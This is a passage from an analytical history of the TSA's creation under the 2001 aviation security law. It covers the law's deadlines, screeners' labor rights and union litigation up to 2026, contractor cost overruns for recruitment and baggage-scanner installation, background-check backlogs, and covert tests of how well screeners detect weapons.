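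| One year (19 November 2002) | Enough federal screeners at every airport outside the pilot program, section 110(c) | The TSA could recruit, check and train a workforce of unknown size |
| 31 December 2002 | Enough explosive detection systems to scan all checked bags, section 110(b) | Manufacturers could build the machines and airports could make room for them |

The first deadline was achievable because the Act allowed alternatives to screening bags by machine, the easiest of which was matching bags to passengers. Matching stops a bomber who checks a suitcase and doesn't board, but not one who is willing to die. This was a large gap to accept two months after 19 men had died carrying out an attack, but many airports could not have started checking every bag by hand or machine immediately.

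The second and third deadlines were closely timed. The TSA had 90 days to take over the airlines' screening contracts. It could keep each one for 180 days and extend it once for another 90. A contract that it took over on the last permitted day would therefore expire 360 days after the Act became law, five days before the deadline for federal screeners. These terms covered the changeover but left almost no room for late hiring.

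The machine deadline depended most on people outside the government. Section 119 let airports spend federal grants on new conveyor belts and baggage areas, so Congress knew they would need building work. It still set one date for every airport, whatever the state of its terminal. The only allowance was for airports without working machines, which had to screen bags in some other way.

The night of drafting also left an error here. The clause on substitute methods keeps them in place until airports meet "subsection (b)(1)(A)", a paragraph that does not exist. The machine requirement is in subsection (d)(1)(A).

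The Act was much less exact about results. Section 130 said the under secretary "may" set acceptable levels of performance for screening within 180 days. After that, he and the secretary had to agree on measurable goals each year, but the Act did not say how many weapons the screeners should find. By contrast, he had to certify to Congress within a year that he had deployed enough screeners. This made it easier to check whether the TSA was on time than whether passengers were safer. Congress may not have been able to set a sensible detection target in November 2001, but it could have required the TSA to publish or report one by a fixed date.

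### Screeners' pay and dismissal

Most federal employees are paid on a common scale, the General Schedule. Many can appeal a dismissal to an independent board, and most can choose a union to bargain for them. Section 114(n) put TSA staff under the FAA's separate personnel system, which the under secretary could adjust.

Section 111(d) went further for screeners by letting the under secretary hire, discipline and dismiss them, and set their pay and conditions, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The TSA could offer whatever pay it needed to recruit quickly, and it could remove a poor screener without a long appeal. But screeners lost outside protection against unfair treatment, and new agency leaders could change their conditions.

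Congress did set some minimum standards. Screeners had to pass an exam and complete 40 hours of classroom training and 60 hours of on-the-job training, well above the FAA's old minimum. A screener who failed a test on a task had to retrain before doing that task again. Private companies at pilot or opt-out airports had to at least match federal screeners' pay and benefits, so they could not compete by cutting wages as the airlines' contractors had.

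### Collective bargaining from 2003 to 2026

Section 111(d) does not mention unions, but in January 2003 James Loy, then the under secretary, used it to bar screeners from collective bargaining, in which a union negotiates pay or working conditions for a whole workforce. He cited the screeners' "critical national security responsibilities". The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), a large union of federal workers, had petitioned for elections in which screeners could choose it to represent them. It also sued, but a federal court dismissed its constitutional claims that September, AFGE (2003) announced.

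The Federal Labor Relations Authority (FLRA), which settles disputes between federal agencies and unions, rejected the petitions in November. According to the FLRA's *Decision and Order on Application for Review* (2003), the union, AFGE, argued that the FAA's personnel system included bargaining rights and that section 114(n) extended them to the TSA. The union said Congress used more specific language when it wanted to let an agency exclude unions. It also pointed out that federal labor law already gave managers extra freedom in emergencies.

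The Authority answered that section 111(d) was an exception to section 114(n). It relied on a 1993 Supreme Court decision that a "notwithstanding" clause overrides conflicting provisions elsewhere, and concluded that the under secretary had "unfettered discretion" over screeners' conditions. This was a strong reading of the text. The security argument for the ban was weaker, because private screeners at the five pilot airports did the same job under federal supervision and could still seek union representation.

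Screeners could still join unions under Loy's order. By 2011 more than 13,000 were paying dues, according to the Transportation Security Administration, although the unions could represent them only as individuals. Before changing its policy that year, the agency interviewed managers at two airports where the private screeners had a union.

After years of poor morale and high attrition, the TSA then allowed limited bargaining (Government Executive, *Judge*, 2026). In 2022 it expanded bargaining rights and introduced pay similar to the General Schedule. In 2024 it signed a contract with AFGE that was supposed to last seven years.

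On 27 February 2025 Kristi Noem, the secretary of homeland security, ordered the agency to cancel the contract. She said it protected poor performers and guaranteed benefits such as paid leave that a few officers abused, according to KSL's *Trump administration must bargain with TSA officers' union, for now, says judge*. She also asked her lawyers for policies that would stop any later administration from restoring bargaining without an act of Congress. She had just undone her predecessors' policy with a memo, and a successor might have undone hers the same way.

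AFGE and other unions sued in Seattle, and on 2 June Judge Marsha Pechman blocked the order while the case continued. She found that the unions would probably show that Noem had abandoned earlier policy without justifying the change, retaliated against AFGE for suing the administration, and revoked bargaining without proper notice (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *American Federation of Government Employees AFL-CIO v. Noem*). The TSA had to resume collecting union dues and handling grievances (Government Executive, 2025).

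Pechman was considering whether the government had lawfully ended an existing contract, and her ruling did not restore a general right to bargain. The labor authority had decided in 2003 that no labor statute forced the TSA to negotiate. But even a clause that overrides other statutes cannot override the Constitution. Pechman also held in August that the court could review whether Noem's decision was reasonable. An agency head with nearly complete discretion might therefore still have to give honest reasons for using it.

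Noem tried again in September 2025 with a new order, which the TSA announced in December. This time she emphasized cost and "the agility required to secure the traveling public", according to FEDagent's *Trump Administration Moves to End TSA Union Representation Despite Court Order*. Government Executive noted that the costs she cited were a tiny share of the agency's budget. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Continue to Recognize TSA Union* (2026) reported her argument that the court's ruling no longer applied because she had withdrawn her first order.

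Judge Jamal Whitehead, who had taken over the case, ruled on 15 January 2026 that the new order, due to take effect three days later, "plainly" violated the injunction. He had the TSA tell its officers that the 2024 contract was still binding, according to AFGE, which represents about 47,000 of them. Law360's *DHS Can't Undo Order Halting TSA Union Deal Cancellation* reported that the court refused to lift the injunction in late July 2026 because the government had not answered two separate grounds for it.

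The dispute has also spread to smaller matters. In October 2026 the union was fighting the TSA's decision to take away officers' chairs, according to *TSA took away its officers’ chairs. The union isn’t sitting quietly* (Newhouse, 2026).

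## Hiring the screeners and installing the baggage machines

The TSA began work in November 2001 with 12 employees. It had one year to put federal screeners at more than 400 airports, and about six weeks longer to scan every checked bag. It met the screener deadline, missed the baggage deadline at some airports, and spent far more on both jobs than Congress had expected.

### The first managers

John Magaw, a former director of the Secret Service, was the first under secretary. He testified before the U.S. Senate in early 2002 alongside Michael Jackson, the deputy secretary of transportation, whose department was helping to run the new agency.

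The TSA made up for its missing staff with "loaned executives", managers lent by companies and other agencies. It divided the work among "Go-Teams", each responsible for particular requirements of the 2001 Act and generally reporting to one or more of the original 12 employees. *Review of the Transportation Security Administration's Management Controls Over the Screener Recruitment* (2005), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Office of Inspector General, describes this arrangement and reports that the teams' coordinators met regularly but had no overall plan linking one requirement to another. This was a serious gap because the tasks depended on each other. The number of screeners an airport needed, for example, depended on which baggage machines it would get.

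In June 2002 the TSA created a central transition team under an executive on loan from private industry, who hired a consulting firm to advise him on government rules. Many of the borrowed managers had long business experience but little or no training in federal purchasing. By then only about six months remained, and the agency had already made some of its most expensive decisions.

Magaw was still answering House members' questions about the budget in June, according to Government Executive's *Purse strings to tighten for Transportation Security Administration* (2002). The TSA had by then chosen James Loy, an admiral who had led the Coast Guard, as its chief operating officer, and he replaced Magaw in July. It is hard to say how much the change mattered, because most of the hiring happened under Loy, but the agency had signed the main contracts and formed the transition team before he took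 charge.

### Paying the old screening companies

On 17 February 2002 the government began paying the 74 companies that already screened passengers for the airlines. The FAA signed the contracts with these companies and managed them until August because the TSA lacked the staff. The FAA had no time to negotiate prices, so it used letter contracts, which commit the government to pay before the two sides agree on final rates. The companies were supposed to base their rates on what the same work had cost them over the previous 12 months.

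*Report on Oversight of Security Screener Contracts, TSA* (Stefani, 2003), an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, examined the 13 companies that accounted for 93 per cent of the contracts' cost. Seven charged the government the same as they had charged the airlines, or slightly more. The other six raised their hourly rates by 58 to 97 per cent. At one airport, a company that had billed airlines $9.83 an hour for a screener billed the government $19.39. The screener's pay rose from $6.90 to $11.50, a little under half of the increase. Another company raised its rate by $7.85 an hour and its screeners' pay by $1.

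The auditors estimated that the six companies would charge about $305 million more by November than they would have charged the airlines. About $165 million of that was for higher overhead, which the companies could not adequately document. Two companies also billed for meal breaks, and one billed for employees who were on vacation.

Some of the extra money was probably well spent. The administration had feared in October 2001 that screeners would leave before their replacements arrived, and better pay gave them a reason to stay. But the companies also had a strong bargaining position, because the government could not open the checkpoints without them and they were going to lose the business in November 2002 whatever they charged.

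### From Baltimore to 424 airports

The TSA started with Baltimore-Washington International Airport. It trained about 600 screeners to go from airport to airport, run the checkpoints at first and help train the permanent staff. Screeners without experience would start at $23,600 a year, nearly twice the full-time pay at the old wage of $6.00 an hour.

*Key Challenges Facing the Transportation Security Administration* (Mead, 2002) reports that in Baltimore, 36 per cent of the applicants whom recruiters contacted to schedule an assessment turned up, and a third of those passed. The TSA therefore had to contact about 100 applicants to find 12 it could hire. Lockheed Martin, the training contractor, did not at first supply X-ray machines, so trainees practiced at checkpoints that had closed for the night.

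By 1 June the TSA had hired 1,248 of the 33,000 passenger screeners it thought it needed. Six weeks later it had 2,475, and another 4,000 people had accepted offers, according to Government Executive's *Transportation agency may miss security deadlines* (2002). Hiring then sped up. Government Executive's *TSA chief* (2002) reported that the agency had hired more than 26,000 by the time Loy told senators in September that he would meet the November deadline. At the peak that autumn, the TSA and its contractors were hiring about 5,000 people a week.

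The TSA took months to settle the order in which airports would change over. It did not give its recruiters a schedule until 14 June because it was still redesigning checkpoints and deciding where equipment would go. The dates then slipped by about a month on average, and by as much as 85 days at some airports. The TSA also kept changing the number of screeners each airport would get, raising the requirement at larger airports by 18 per cent and cutting it at smaller ones by 56 per cent.

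On 23 October federal screeners were working at 195 airports. By 19 November they were working at all 424 that the Act required, and private screeners remained at the five pilot airports. The TSA converted 229 airports in those last 27 days, more than eight a day.

This was a considerable achievement for an agency that had not existed a year earlier. In June, Mead had told Congress that TSA staff "could not be working any faster or harder", but he would not predict that they would finish.

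### What it cost to recruit a screener

NCS Pearson, a testing company from Minnesota, ran the recruitment. The TSA asked for bids in January 2002 without knowing how many screeners it wanted, and told bidders to assume 28,000 to 50,000 or more. It awarded Pearson the contract on 25 February. Because the amount of work was uncertain, the contract paid for hours worked, up to a ceiling, instead of setting a fixed price. Under such a contract the government bears most of the risk that costs will rise, so it has to supervise the work closely.

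Applicants first answered questions online. Those who passed went to an assessment center for three computer tests and an interview, followed by physical and medical tests. Anyone who passed everything was qualified, and the TSA could offer them a job subject to a background check.

The table uses the DHS inspector general's figures to compare Pearson's bid with what happened. The last three rows are calculated from the others.

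| | Pearson's bid, February 2002 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contract ceiling | $103.4 million | $741.5 million |
| People assessed | 35,000 | 328,000 |
| People qualified | 30,000 | 129,000 |
| People hired | 30,000 | 56,267 |
| Cost per person hired | $3,450 | $13,180 |
| People assessed per person hired | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| Cost per person assessed | $2,960 | $2,260 |

The total cost rose sevenfold and the cost per hire nearly fourfold, but the cost per person assessed fell. Pearson invoiced about $885 million before the final settlement, and even at that price each assessment cost about $2,700, less than in the bid. The bill therefore rose mainly because Pearson assessed more than nine times as many people as it had planned.

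That growth had three parts:

- **More hires.** The TSA hired 56,267 screeners instead of 30,000, or 1.88 times as many.
- **A reserve.** The TSA decided to keep a pool of approved applicants for future vacancies. Pearson ended up qualifying 2.29 people for each one hired, whereas its bid had assumed one.
- **More failures.** Pearson had to assess 2.54 people to find one who qualified, instead of 1.17, an increase by a factor of 2.18.

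Multiplying 1.88 by 2.29 by 2.18 gives about 9.4, the full increase from 35,000 assessments to 328,000.

The TSA needed more hires largely because of the Act's baggage requirement, but the reserve was its own choice. At the pass rate Pearson saw, finding 56,267 qualified people would have taken about 143,000 assessments, fewer than half the number actually carried out. That comparison overstates the possible saving, because some qualified applicants would have turned down the job or failed their background checks, and the TSA later had to replace screeners who left. Still, it suggests that the reserve was one of the most expensive decisions in the program.

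### Hotels and the missing decision-maker

Newspapers paid more attention to where the assessments took place. Pearson had planned to use its own network of testing offices, but within a month of signing the contract, the TSA told it to set up temporary centers within two hours' drive of the airports they served. The FAA had recruited air marshals in a similar way, giving all the tests in one place on one day. Pearson eventually opened about 150 centers, many of them in hotels.

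Senators Dorgan and Wyden asked for the inspector general's review after press reports about one assessment site, a resort and spa in Telluride, Colorado. Pearson's site-finding firm had looked at 13 hotels in four towns. Most could not offer rooms for long enough, and many could not install a fast data line in time. Pearson assessed 170 people at the resort, and the TSA hired 51 of them, at a cost of $39,727 each. The cost per hire was much higher in Topeka, Kansas, where the TSA hired four people at $143,432 each. These figures are based on what Pearson invoiced before the settlement and include a share of its general costs.

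Remote hotels accounted for only a small part of the bill, though they drew headlines. The 20 centers with the highest cost per hire had combined site costs of about $19 million. The New York center alone cost nearly $30 million, and all the centers together cost $435 million.

A better criticism is that nobody compared the options. The TSA admitted doing no cost-benefit analysis before ordering the temporary centers, and its files contained no study of whether Pearson's existing offices could have handled some of the work. The auditors could not find out who had made the decision. DHS officials later said that the TSA and Pearson had made it together, after too few candidates came to Pearson's own centers during the Baltimore hiring. The Vindicator's *Contract to hire screeners adds $343 million, but why?* reported that internal government documents conflicted with officials' accounts. No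 one estimated what the original plan would have cost at the larger scale, so how much the change added to the cost is unknown.

### An overrun that the TSA saw coming

The TSA knew by April 2002 that the contract could cost $542 million, more than five times its ceiling. In July Pearson warned that it was working "at risk", meaning the government might not pay it for work beyond the approved funding. TSA managers told it to carry on and do whatever was necessary to meet the deadline, even outside the scope of the contract. The contracting officer did not formally approve the new scope until 6 September, when the ceiling rose to $154 million. The ceiling reached $344 million by the end of that month and $660 million on 4 November.

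Pearson ran up costs of more than $160 million a month in September and October, according to *Aviation Security Costs, Transportation Security Administration* (Mead, 2003). The contract gave the company no incentive to save money. A TSA review of one subcontractor's $18 million in expenses found that $6 million to $9 million appeared wasteful or abusive. The TSA blamed a "complete breakdown of management controls" at Pearson.

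The agency's own records were also poor. At one point it had committed $303 million more under the contract than its accounting system showed. The gap put it at risk of breaking the law that forbids agencies from spending money Congress has not provided.

The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which audits contractors' bills for the Pentagon and other departments, found that $298 million in costs lacked adequate support, though not all of that money was necessarily wasted. The agency declined to give an overall opinion because neither Pearson nor the TSA could supply enough information. Pearson and the TSA settled at $741 million in December 2004. In 2008, according to the Department of Justice, Pearson also settled allegations that it had billed the wrong rates for subcontractors' labor.

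### More screeners than Congress expected

At the end of 2002 the TSA had nearly 62,000 screeners, more than twice the 28,000 posts Mineta had mentioned in September 2001. Its total workforce was about 66,000. The DHS inspector general's count of screeners was lower, at 56,267. The discrepancy reflects poor personnel records, as the TSA's offices, its contractors and the government's central personnel office all kept different figures.

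Checked bags accounted for most of the difference. At the checkpoints alone, the TSA's plan for 33,000 passenger screeners was only 18 per cent above the early estimate.

In the summer of 2002, Congress tried to limit the TSA's growth with a spending law that capped the agency at 45,000 full-time permanent positions. The TSA gave about 28,000 people temporary appointments and argued that the cap did not apply to them. It then had about 38,000 permanent employees, well under the cap, but its total workforce exceeded the cap by 21,000. The cap therefore affected whether screeners were permanent or temporary more than it reduced their number.

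Part-time work might have cut costs more, since airports are busy for only part of the day. The TSA said in June 2002 that a fifth of its screeners would be part-time or seasonal. By December only 1,225 were part-time, about 2 per cent.

Mead also criticized the pay of employees who weren't screeners. The Act had freed the TSA from the normal federal pay scale, and by June 2002 more than half of the 313 such employees it had hired earned over $100,000. High pay probably helped it recruit experienced people quickly, but these salaries would continue after the rush.

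### Screeners at work before their background checks

The TSA planned to check its screeners more thoroughly than the airlines had checked theirs. Before September 2001, the airlines had looked into an applicant's work history and sent fingerprints to the FBI only if something seemed wrong. The TSA planned four checks. Before a new screener started training, it was supposed to run a fingerprint search and have the data company ChoicePoint do a search that included credit records and terrorist watchlists. A more detailed federal investigation and calls to employers and references could come later.

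The volume overwhelmed the office in charge. The TSA and its contractors reviewed an estimated 1.7 million applications and completed more than 360,000 checks, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Review of Background Checks for Federal Passenger and Baggage Screeners* (2004). In a sample of 193 screeners, about two-thirds had started work before the TSA evaluated their fingerprint results. Thousands of the ChoicePoint searches went unreviewed until February 2003, by which time the people they covered might already have worked at a checkpoint for months.

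That same month, after Pearson's contract ended, TSA staff collected more than 500 boxes of paperwork from the company. The boxes held unsorted original forms for over 20,000 screeners. Pearson had never sent the forms to the federal personnel office, so thousands of the detailed investigations had not begun. Meanwhile, contractors had run more than 31,000 of these investigations on people who were not on the payroll by the end of May 2003. The auditors put the cost of unnecessary checks at over $7 million. Comparing the lists of investigations and employees would have prevented much of this.

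At the end of May 2003, federal background investigations were still unfinished for 35,480 of the TSA's 53,505 screeners. This was less serious than it looks, because an investigation of someone hired in December would normally have run until late June. The 1,015 screeners without a completed fingerprint check are more worrying, because the TSA had intended to finish that check before training them.

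Dismissals were slow and sometimes wrong. The auditors followed 13 disqualified screeners at one airport. For 12 of them, the airport took between 89 and 255 days to deactivate the screener's badge after the TSA had rejected the fingerprint results. The TSA also reinstated 129 of 309 screeners who challenged their dismissal between about March and July 2003. It had adopted the department's personnel manual, which required it to let people respond to the evidence before firing them, but it generally had not done so.

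Fingerprint results were also easy to misread because they often listed an arrest but not whether it led to a conviction. One airport re-fingerprinted its screeners and identified 38 as having disqualifying records. Only one of those records showed a clearly disqualifying conviction. Another 32 were missing the outcome of the arrest, and after further research the TSA disqualified ten of those screeners. News reports based on raw fingerprint results could therefore exaggerate a real risk.

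After a House subcommittee set a deadline of 1 October 2003, the TSA added staff and contractors and cleared most of the backlog.

### Seven thousand baggage machines

Screening checked bags required equipment as well as people. The Act required explosive detection systems, which are X-ray scanners about the size of a minivan, adapted from medical CT technology. They take hundreds of images of a bag and sound an alarm if something inside resembles an explosive. The TSA also used trace machines, which check for explosive residue on a swab that a screener has wiped over the bag. These are much smaller and cheaper, but the result depends on how carefully the screener takes the sample.

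Before the attacks, the FAA had planned to equip all airports to screen checked bags by 2014. The 2001 Act moved that date up to the end of 2002. In June 2002, only 56 airports had any of this equipment, with 200 scanners and 200 trace machines between them. The TSA's plan called for about 1,100 scanners and 6,000 trace machines. It used so many trace machines partly because manufacturers could not build scanners quickly enough at first.

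The scanners already in place were also underused. In April 2002, 70 per cent of them handled 750 bags a day or fewer, although each could have scanned 1,250 in ten hours. Mead pointed out that the TSA was missing a chance to learn how the machines worked under a full load before it installed hundreds more.

Finding room for the scanners was a bigger obstacle. Mead had warned in February that they were too large for airport lobbies and that fitting them into baggage areas could require extensive construction, according to Government Executive's *Aviation security agency challenged by explosive-detection deadline* (2002). He did not believe the work could be finished by December.

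On 7 June the TSA gave a division of the aircraft maker Boeing a contract worth an estimated $508 million to survey the airports, modify the buildings, install the machines and train the staff. The TSA would buy the machines separately. Boeing (2002) announced that its partner Siemens would direct the installation. Boeing had less than seven months to finish the whole job, and the TSA expected to spend nearly $2.5 million a day. By September Boeing had not begun its surveys at 161 of the 429 airports. Some of the work repeated what airports had already done. Dallas–Fort Worth, for example, had spent 12 weeks and over $2 million assessing its own needs.

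In July a House committee voted to postpone the baggage deadline by a year. Several senators disliked a general extension but were open to waivers for particular airports. Congress settled on something close to the waivers in the Homeland Security Act of November 2002, which effectively extended the deadline to 31 December 2003 for airports that could not meet the original one.

By the original deadline the TSA had deployed an estimated 1,100 scanners and 5,000 trace machines. At airports where the equipment was not ready, it used the other methods the Act allowed, so it had some way of checking every bag. GAO later found that the TSA had not fully met the extended deadline either. Around the end of February 2004, security directors at the 21 largest airports estimated that, on average, 12 per cent of checked bags there still went through neither kind of machine.

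By December 2003 the TSA had changed Boeing's contract 54 times, raising its base value to $1.2 billion and extending it from seven to 18 months, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *TSA Accused of Overpaying Boeing for Airport Security Contract*. To pay for it, the TSA used $500 million of the $738 million that Congress had set aside in 2002 for modifying airports. The agency considered this proper because Boeing was doing much of that work, but airport associations objected.

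### The price of putting machines in lobbies

The TSA put most of the scanners in airport lobbies despite the machines' size, and screeners there have to lift every bag on and off a machine. The alternative is an in-line system, which builds the scanners into the conveyor belts that carry bags from the check-in desk to the plane, so screeners handle only the bags that set off an alarm.

In-line scanners needed far fewer screeners than lobby machines. The TSA told the White House budget office in January 2004 that a typical lobby unit, with one scanner and three trace machines, checked 376 bags an hour and needed 19 screeners, or about 20 bags an hour per screener. An in-line scanner, built into the conveyor belt, could check about 425 bags an hour with the equivalent of 4.25 screeners, or about 100 per screener.

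Dallas–Fort Worth had worked out what this meant before the TSA installed its machines:

| | Mostly in-line scanners | Mostly trace machines in lobbies |
|---|---|---|
| Building work and equipment | $281 million | $67 million |
| Screeners needed | 628 | 1,444 |
| Screeners' salaries per year | $31.4 million | $72.3 million |
| Total over ten years | $595 million | $790 million |

The ten-year totals leave out maintenance, pay rises and interest. In-line scanners would have cost $214 million more to install and saved $40.9 million a year, so the savings would have covered the extra cost in a little over five years.

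The TSA later studied nine airports where it had agreed to help pay for in-line systems, and estimated that it would recover its investment in just over a year. It was comparing in-line scanners with stand-alone scanners, while the Dallas–Fort Worth figures mainly compared them with trace machines. The TSA also expected the airports to pay a quarter of the construction costs. The payback periods are therefore hard to compare, but in both estimates in-line systems were the better investment at large airports.

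Lobby machines caused other problems. Security directors told GAO that injuries from lifting bags were a significant concern at 110 airports using trace machines and at 65 using scanners. The machines also created crowds in areas that anyone could enter. TSA officials worried that someone could attack these crowds, as gunmen had attacked passengers at the Rome and Vienna airports in 1985.

Still, by using the lobbies, the TSA could begin screening bags for explosives years earlier than the FAA had planned. A permanent system could sometimes be installed faster, as it was at Boston's Logan airport. The TSA approved Logan's plan by June 2002, and the airport completed its in-line system in January 2003 for $116 million. But Logan had a plan ready and was willing to start at once. The TSA could not have done the same at hundreds of airports in the same few months, with two companies supplying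 all the scanners.

The real failure came later, in funding in-line systems. By early 2005 the TSA had agreed to fund them at only nine airports, and it had not analyzed which others would save enough to justify the expense. The TSA and the airport industry estimated that in-line systems would cost $3 billion to more than $5 billion in total. Without that money, airports had to keep using a temporary arrangement that needed far more staff.

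### How much the deadline explains

Congress deliberately set difficult deadlines. "We knew they were hard to meet when we set them", one senator said at a U.S. Senate hearing in 2002. The deadlines caused some of the extra cost. With more time, the FAA could have negotiated the screening companies' rates before paying them, the TSA could have settled its staffing numbers before hiring Pearson, and more airports could have rebuilt their baggage areas before the machines arrived.

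Late funding made this worse. The TSA asked for an extra $4.4 billion in April 2002, but Congress did not pass the spending bill until the summer. To keep the TSA from running out of money, the administration moved $760 million to it from the Federal Emergency Management Agency. In July Peter DeFazio accused the White House budget office of not fully supporting the request, and said Mineta had been slow to raise the problem. The shortage may have caused some of the delay in funding Pearson's contract, although TSA staff also said they doubted Pearson's estimates.

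Other failures had little to do with time pressure. GAO reported that through December 2003 the TSA paid Boeing $44 million in provisional award fees, which were supposed to reward good work, without evaluating its performance. The TSA also paid Boeing $7.6 million toward reducing the scanners' false alarms, which the manufacturers were already under contract to do. And it did not require Boeing to record its spending by airport, so GAO could not work out how much had gone to permanent systems at eight airports.

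The TSA disputed part of this criticism. A spokeswoman said the payments were reasonable given the market and the many deadlines Congress had set. In 2007 the agency told Congress that it had reviewed the fees and found nothing to recover, according to GAO's *Transportation Security Administration* (2006), a page GAO later updated. The TSA was judging its own contract, so this is weaker evidence than an outside audit would have been.

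The deadline was partly to blame for the weak supervision, because it left the TSA little time to hire purchasing staff. When the agency signed Pearson's contract, it had one contracting officer, who was also responsible for many other large contracts. The purchasing office had 13 people by June, which was still too few, and 73 in January 2005. Hiring that many specialists in the first three months would have been hard.

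A later contract suggests that the pressure of the national changeover was not solely to blame for the TSA's earlier contracting problems. In 2016, with no such changeover to complete and 15 years of experience, the agency hired the consulting firm Accenture to recruit staff, for up to $290 million. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *TSA Needs to Improve Its Oversight for Human Capital Contracts* (2021) found that the TSA had again failed to plan its requirements properly before awarding the contract, and had not accurately estimated the cost of all the changes it made.

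The TSA could also have used the Pentagon's contract auditors sooner. It did not bring them in until August 2002, six months after the interim screening contracts began. They corrected the rates for five of the screening companies, saving at least $67 million. By February 2003 the TSA had proposed using them on the Boeing contract but had not yet done so. Using them from the start would probably not have slowed the hiring or the installation, because they could have checked the bills while the work went on.

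## Checking whether the new workforce did better

Congress replaced the airlines' screeners because they missed too many weapons. Twenty-five years later it is still hard to say whether their federal successors miss fewer. The TSA keeps its detection rates secret, testers have kept changing what they carry, and nobody ran a proper comparison during the changeover. The public evidence suggests that detection improved little in the first few years, and that private and federal screeners did about equally well when they had the same pay, training and rules.

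Counting hijackings would not show whether the new workforce did better, because attackers are rare and other defenses changed at the same time. Clark Kent Ervin, the first DHS inspector general, thought in 2007 that flying had become safer, but he credited hardened cockpit doors, armed pilots and extra air marshals. In *Statement of Clark Kent Ervin Before the House Homeland Security Committee* (2007), he told Congress that sneaking a weapon past a screener was as easy as it had been on September 11.

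### Tests before and after the changeover

The nearest thing to a baseline is a set of undercover tests that President Bush ordered after the attacks. The Transportation Department's inspector general ran them at 32 airports between November 2001 and early February 2002, before the TSA took over the screening contracts. Screeners missed 48 per cent of prohibited items, according to Government Executive's *Airport security has nowhere to go but up, experts say* (2002), which cited a leaked audit. They missed 70 per cent of knives, 60 per cent of simulated explosives and 30 per cent of guns, a source told CBS News.

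Like the FAA's old combined rate, the overall figure depends on the mix of objects tested. If the testers used only those three kinds, guns must have made up at least two in five tests, or the overall figure would have been higher than 48 per cent.

In June 2002 the TSA ran its own tests, also at 32 airports. Screeners missed about a quarter of the fake guns and bombs in 387 attempts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Airport Security Flaws Bring Criticism*. Federal hiring had barely begun, so the workforce had hardly changed. Leaving out knives would explain little of the drop, since an even mix of guns and bombs at the earlier rates would still give a miss rate of 45 per cent. Either the contractors' screeners improved a great deal in four months or the testers hid things less carefully.

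A better comparison came in 2003, when Ervin's staff ran hundreds of tests from July to November. In each test, one person tried to get one object through a checkpoint, on the body or in a bag. The staff copied the earlier inspector general's method as closely as was practical, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Passenger and Baggage Screening Procedures At Domestic Airports* (2004). The public version leaves out the results, but Ervin later testified that his teams had gone to the same airports and got the same results, "to the decimal point". A third round, which ended in 2005, also produced the same results.

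This is the strongest evidence that federalization did not improve detection, even though the TSA had nearly doubled screeners' starting pay and minimum training hours by 2003. But Ervin was describing classified figures that nobody outside the government can check, and the exact match must be partly luck. If screeners miss half of all objects, two rounds of 500 tests will typically differ by two or three percentage points even when nothing has changed. The match therefore makes a large improvement unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

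The baseline was also unusual because, as Ervin pointed out, screeners should have been at their most alert just after the attacks. Federal screeners who only matched that performance two years later may still have been better than contractors were on an ordinary day in August 2001.

Ervin's auditors traced most failures to training, equipment, procedures and supervision. The TSA had no formal refresher training until October 2003, so a screener's skills could fade after the first few weeks. Some screeners did not find out what had set off a metal detector, the same mistake a contractor's screener had made with one of the hijackers at Dulles. After the third round, the auditors wrote that most screeners were diligent but might not improve much without new technology (reproduced in Shostack + Friends Blog, 2005).

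### The five pilot airports

The 2001 Act's experiment with private screeners began in November 2002 in San Francisco, Kansas City, Rochester, Jackson Hole and Tupelo. The TSA chose these airports from 19 applicants and paid about $112 million for the first year.

At the time, the TSA controlled almost everything that a private company might have done differently. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the TSA Passenger and Baggage Screening Pilot Program* (2004), the TSA set the number of screeners, approved every applicant and trained everyone it approved. In San Francisco, the contractor, Covenant Aviation Security, wanted to hire 225 applicants it had interviewed and tested. The TSA's assessment center turned down 155 of them, and TSA headquarters would not explain the criteria. Jackson Hole's contractor was the airport's own board, which was a local government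 body rather than a private company.

When Kansas City ran short of staff, the TSA sent 68 federal screeners for two months, at a cost of over $1 million, so some of the "private" checkpoints had federal screeners. TSA headquarters also barred contractors from running their own covert tests because it feared that fake bombs would cause panic. Ervin (2004) told a House subcommittee in *Statement of Clark Kent Ervin* that the TSA's local staff in Kansas City had asked for permission, got no reply and let the contractor run the tests.

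TSA officials told GAO that they wanted every airport to follow the same procedures so that security would be consistent. That was a reasonable aim for a new security agency, but it left the pilot program with little to test.

The consulting firm BearingPoint evaluated the private screening program for the TSA from 1 December 2003 to 19 March 2004, according to Government Executive's *Study fuels fight over use of private airport screeners* (2004). It found no evidence that any of the five airports performed below the federal average, and it found credible data that Kansas City did better in some areas. Costs did not differ significantly. The TSA (2004) announced that passengers at the larger airports waited slightly less but had less confidence in the private screeners. FlightGlobal reported that BearingPoint's evaluation director told the House the program's design "severely limits the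 opportunity for difference in the two models".

The TSA's covert tests also showed similar results for both groups, but they could have missed a sizeable difference. Of the 1,164 checkpoint tests the agency ran between September 2002 and February 2004, only 98 took place at the pilot airports. If screeners missed about half the objects, 98 tests would leave a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. The TSA ran only ten checked-bag tests at the pilot airports, far too few to compare the two groups. GAO warned that the results could not be generalized even to the airports where the tests took place.

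Both sides could use these findings. Ervin said the two groups had performed "about the same, which is to say, equally poorly". Robert Poole, a longtime advocate of private screening, wrote that every study had found the pilot airports as good as the TSA or better (quoted in View from the Wing's *Private Screeners Are At Least As Good If Not Better*). Poole had a legal point, because under the 2001 Act private companies only had to match federal screeners for airports to opt out.

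In April 2005, a House member who had seen a classified congressional investigation said it had found private screeners better than government screeners at detecting dangerous objects (Miller 2005, *Private Screeners Outperform Gov't Workers*). Without the figures, nobody can tell whether the difference was larger than chance would produce.

### Later tests and leaks

Most later results reached the public through the press. Police Magazine (2007) reported TSA tests from 2006 in Los Angeles and Chicago, and Ervin told Congress about results from Newark and San Francisco. In June 2015 ABC News reported that DHS testers got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, and the department reassigned the TSA's acting head. After another round of tests in 2017, a source told ABC that the failure rate was about 80 per cent.

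| Tests | Screeners | Attempts | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 airports, November 2001 to February 2002 | Contractors | No figure | 48% |
| 32 airports, June 2002 | Nearly all contractors | 387 | About 25% |
| Newark, reported in 2006 | Federal | 22 | 91% |
| Los Angeles, 2006 | Federal | 70 | 75% |
| Chicago O'Hare, 2006 | Federal | 75 | 60% |
| San Francisco, 2006 | Private | No figure | 20% |
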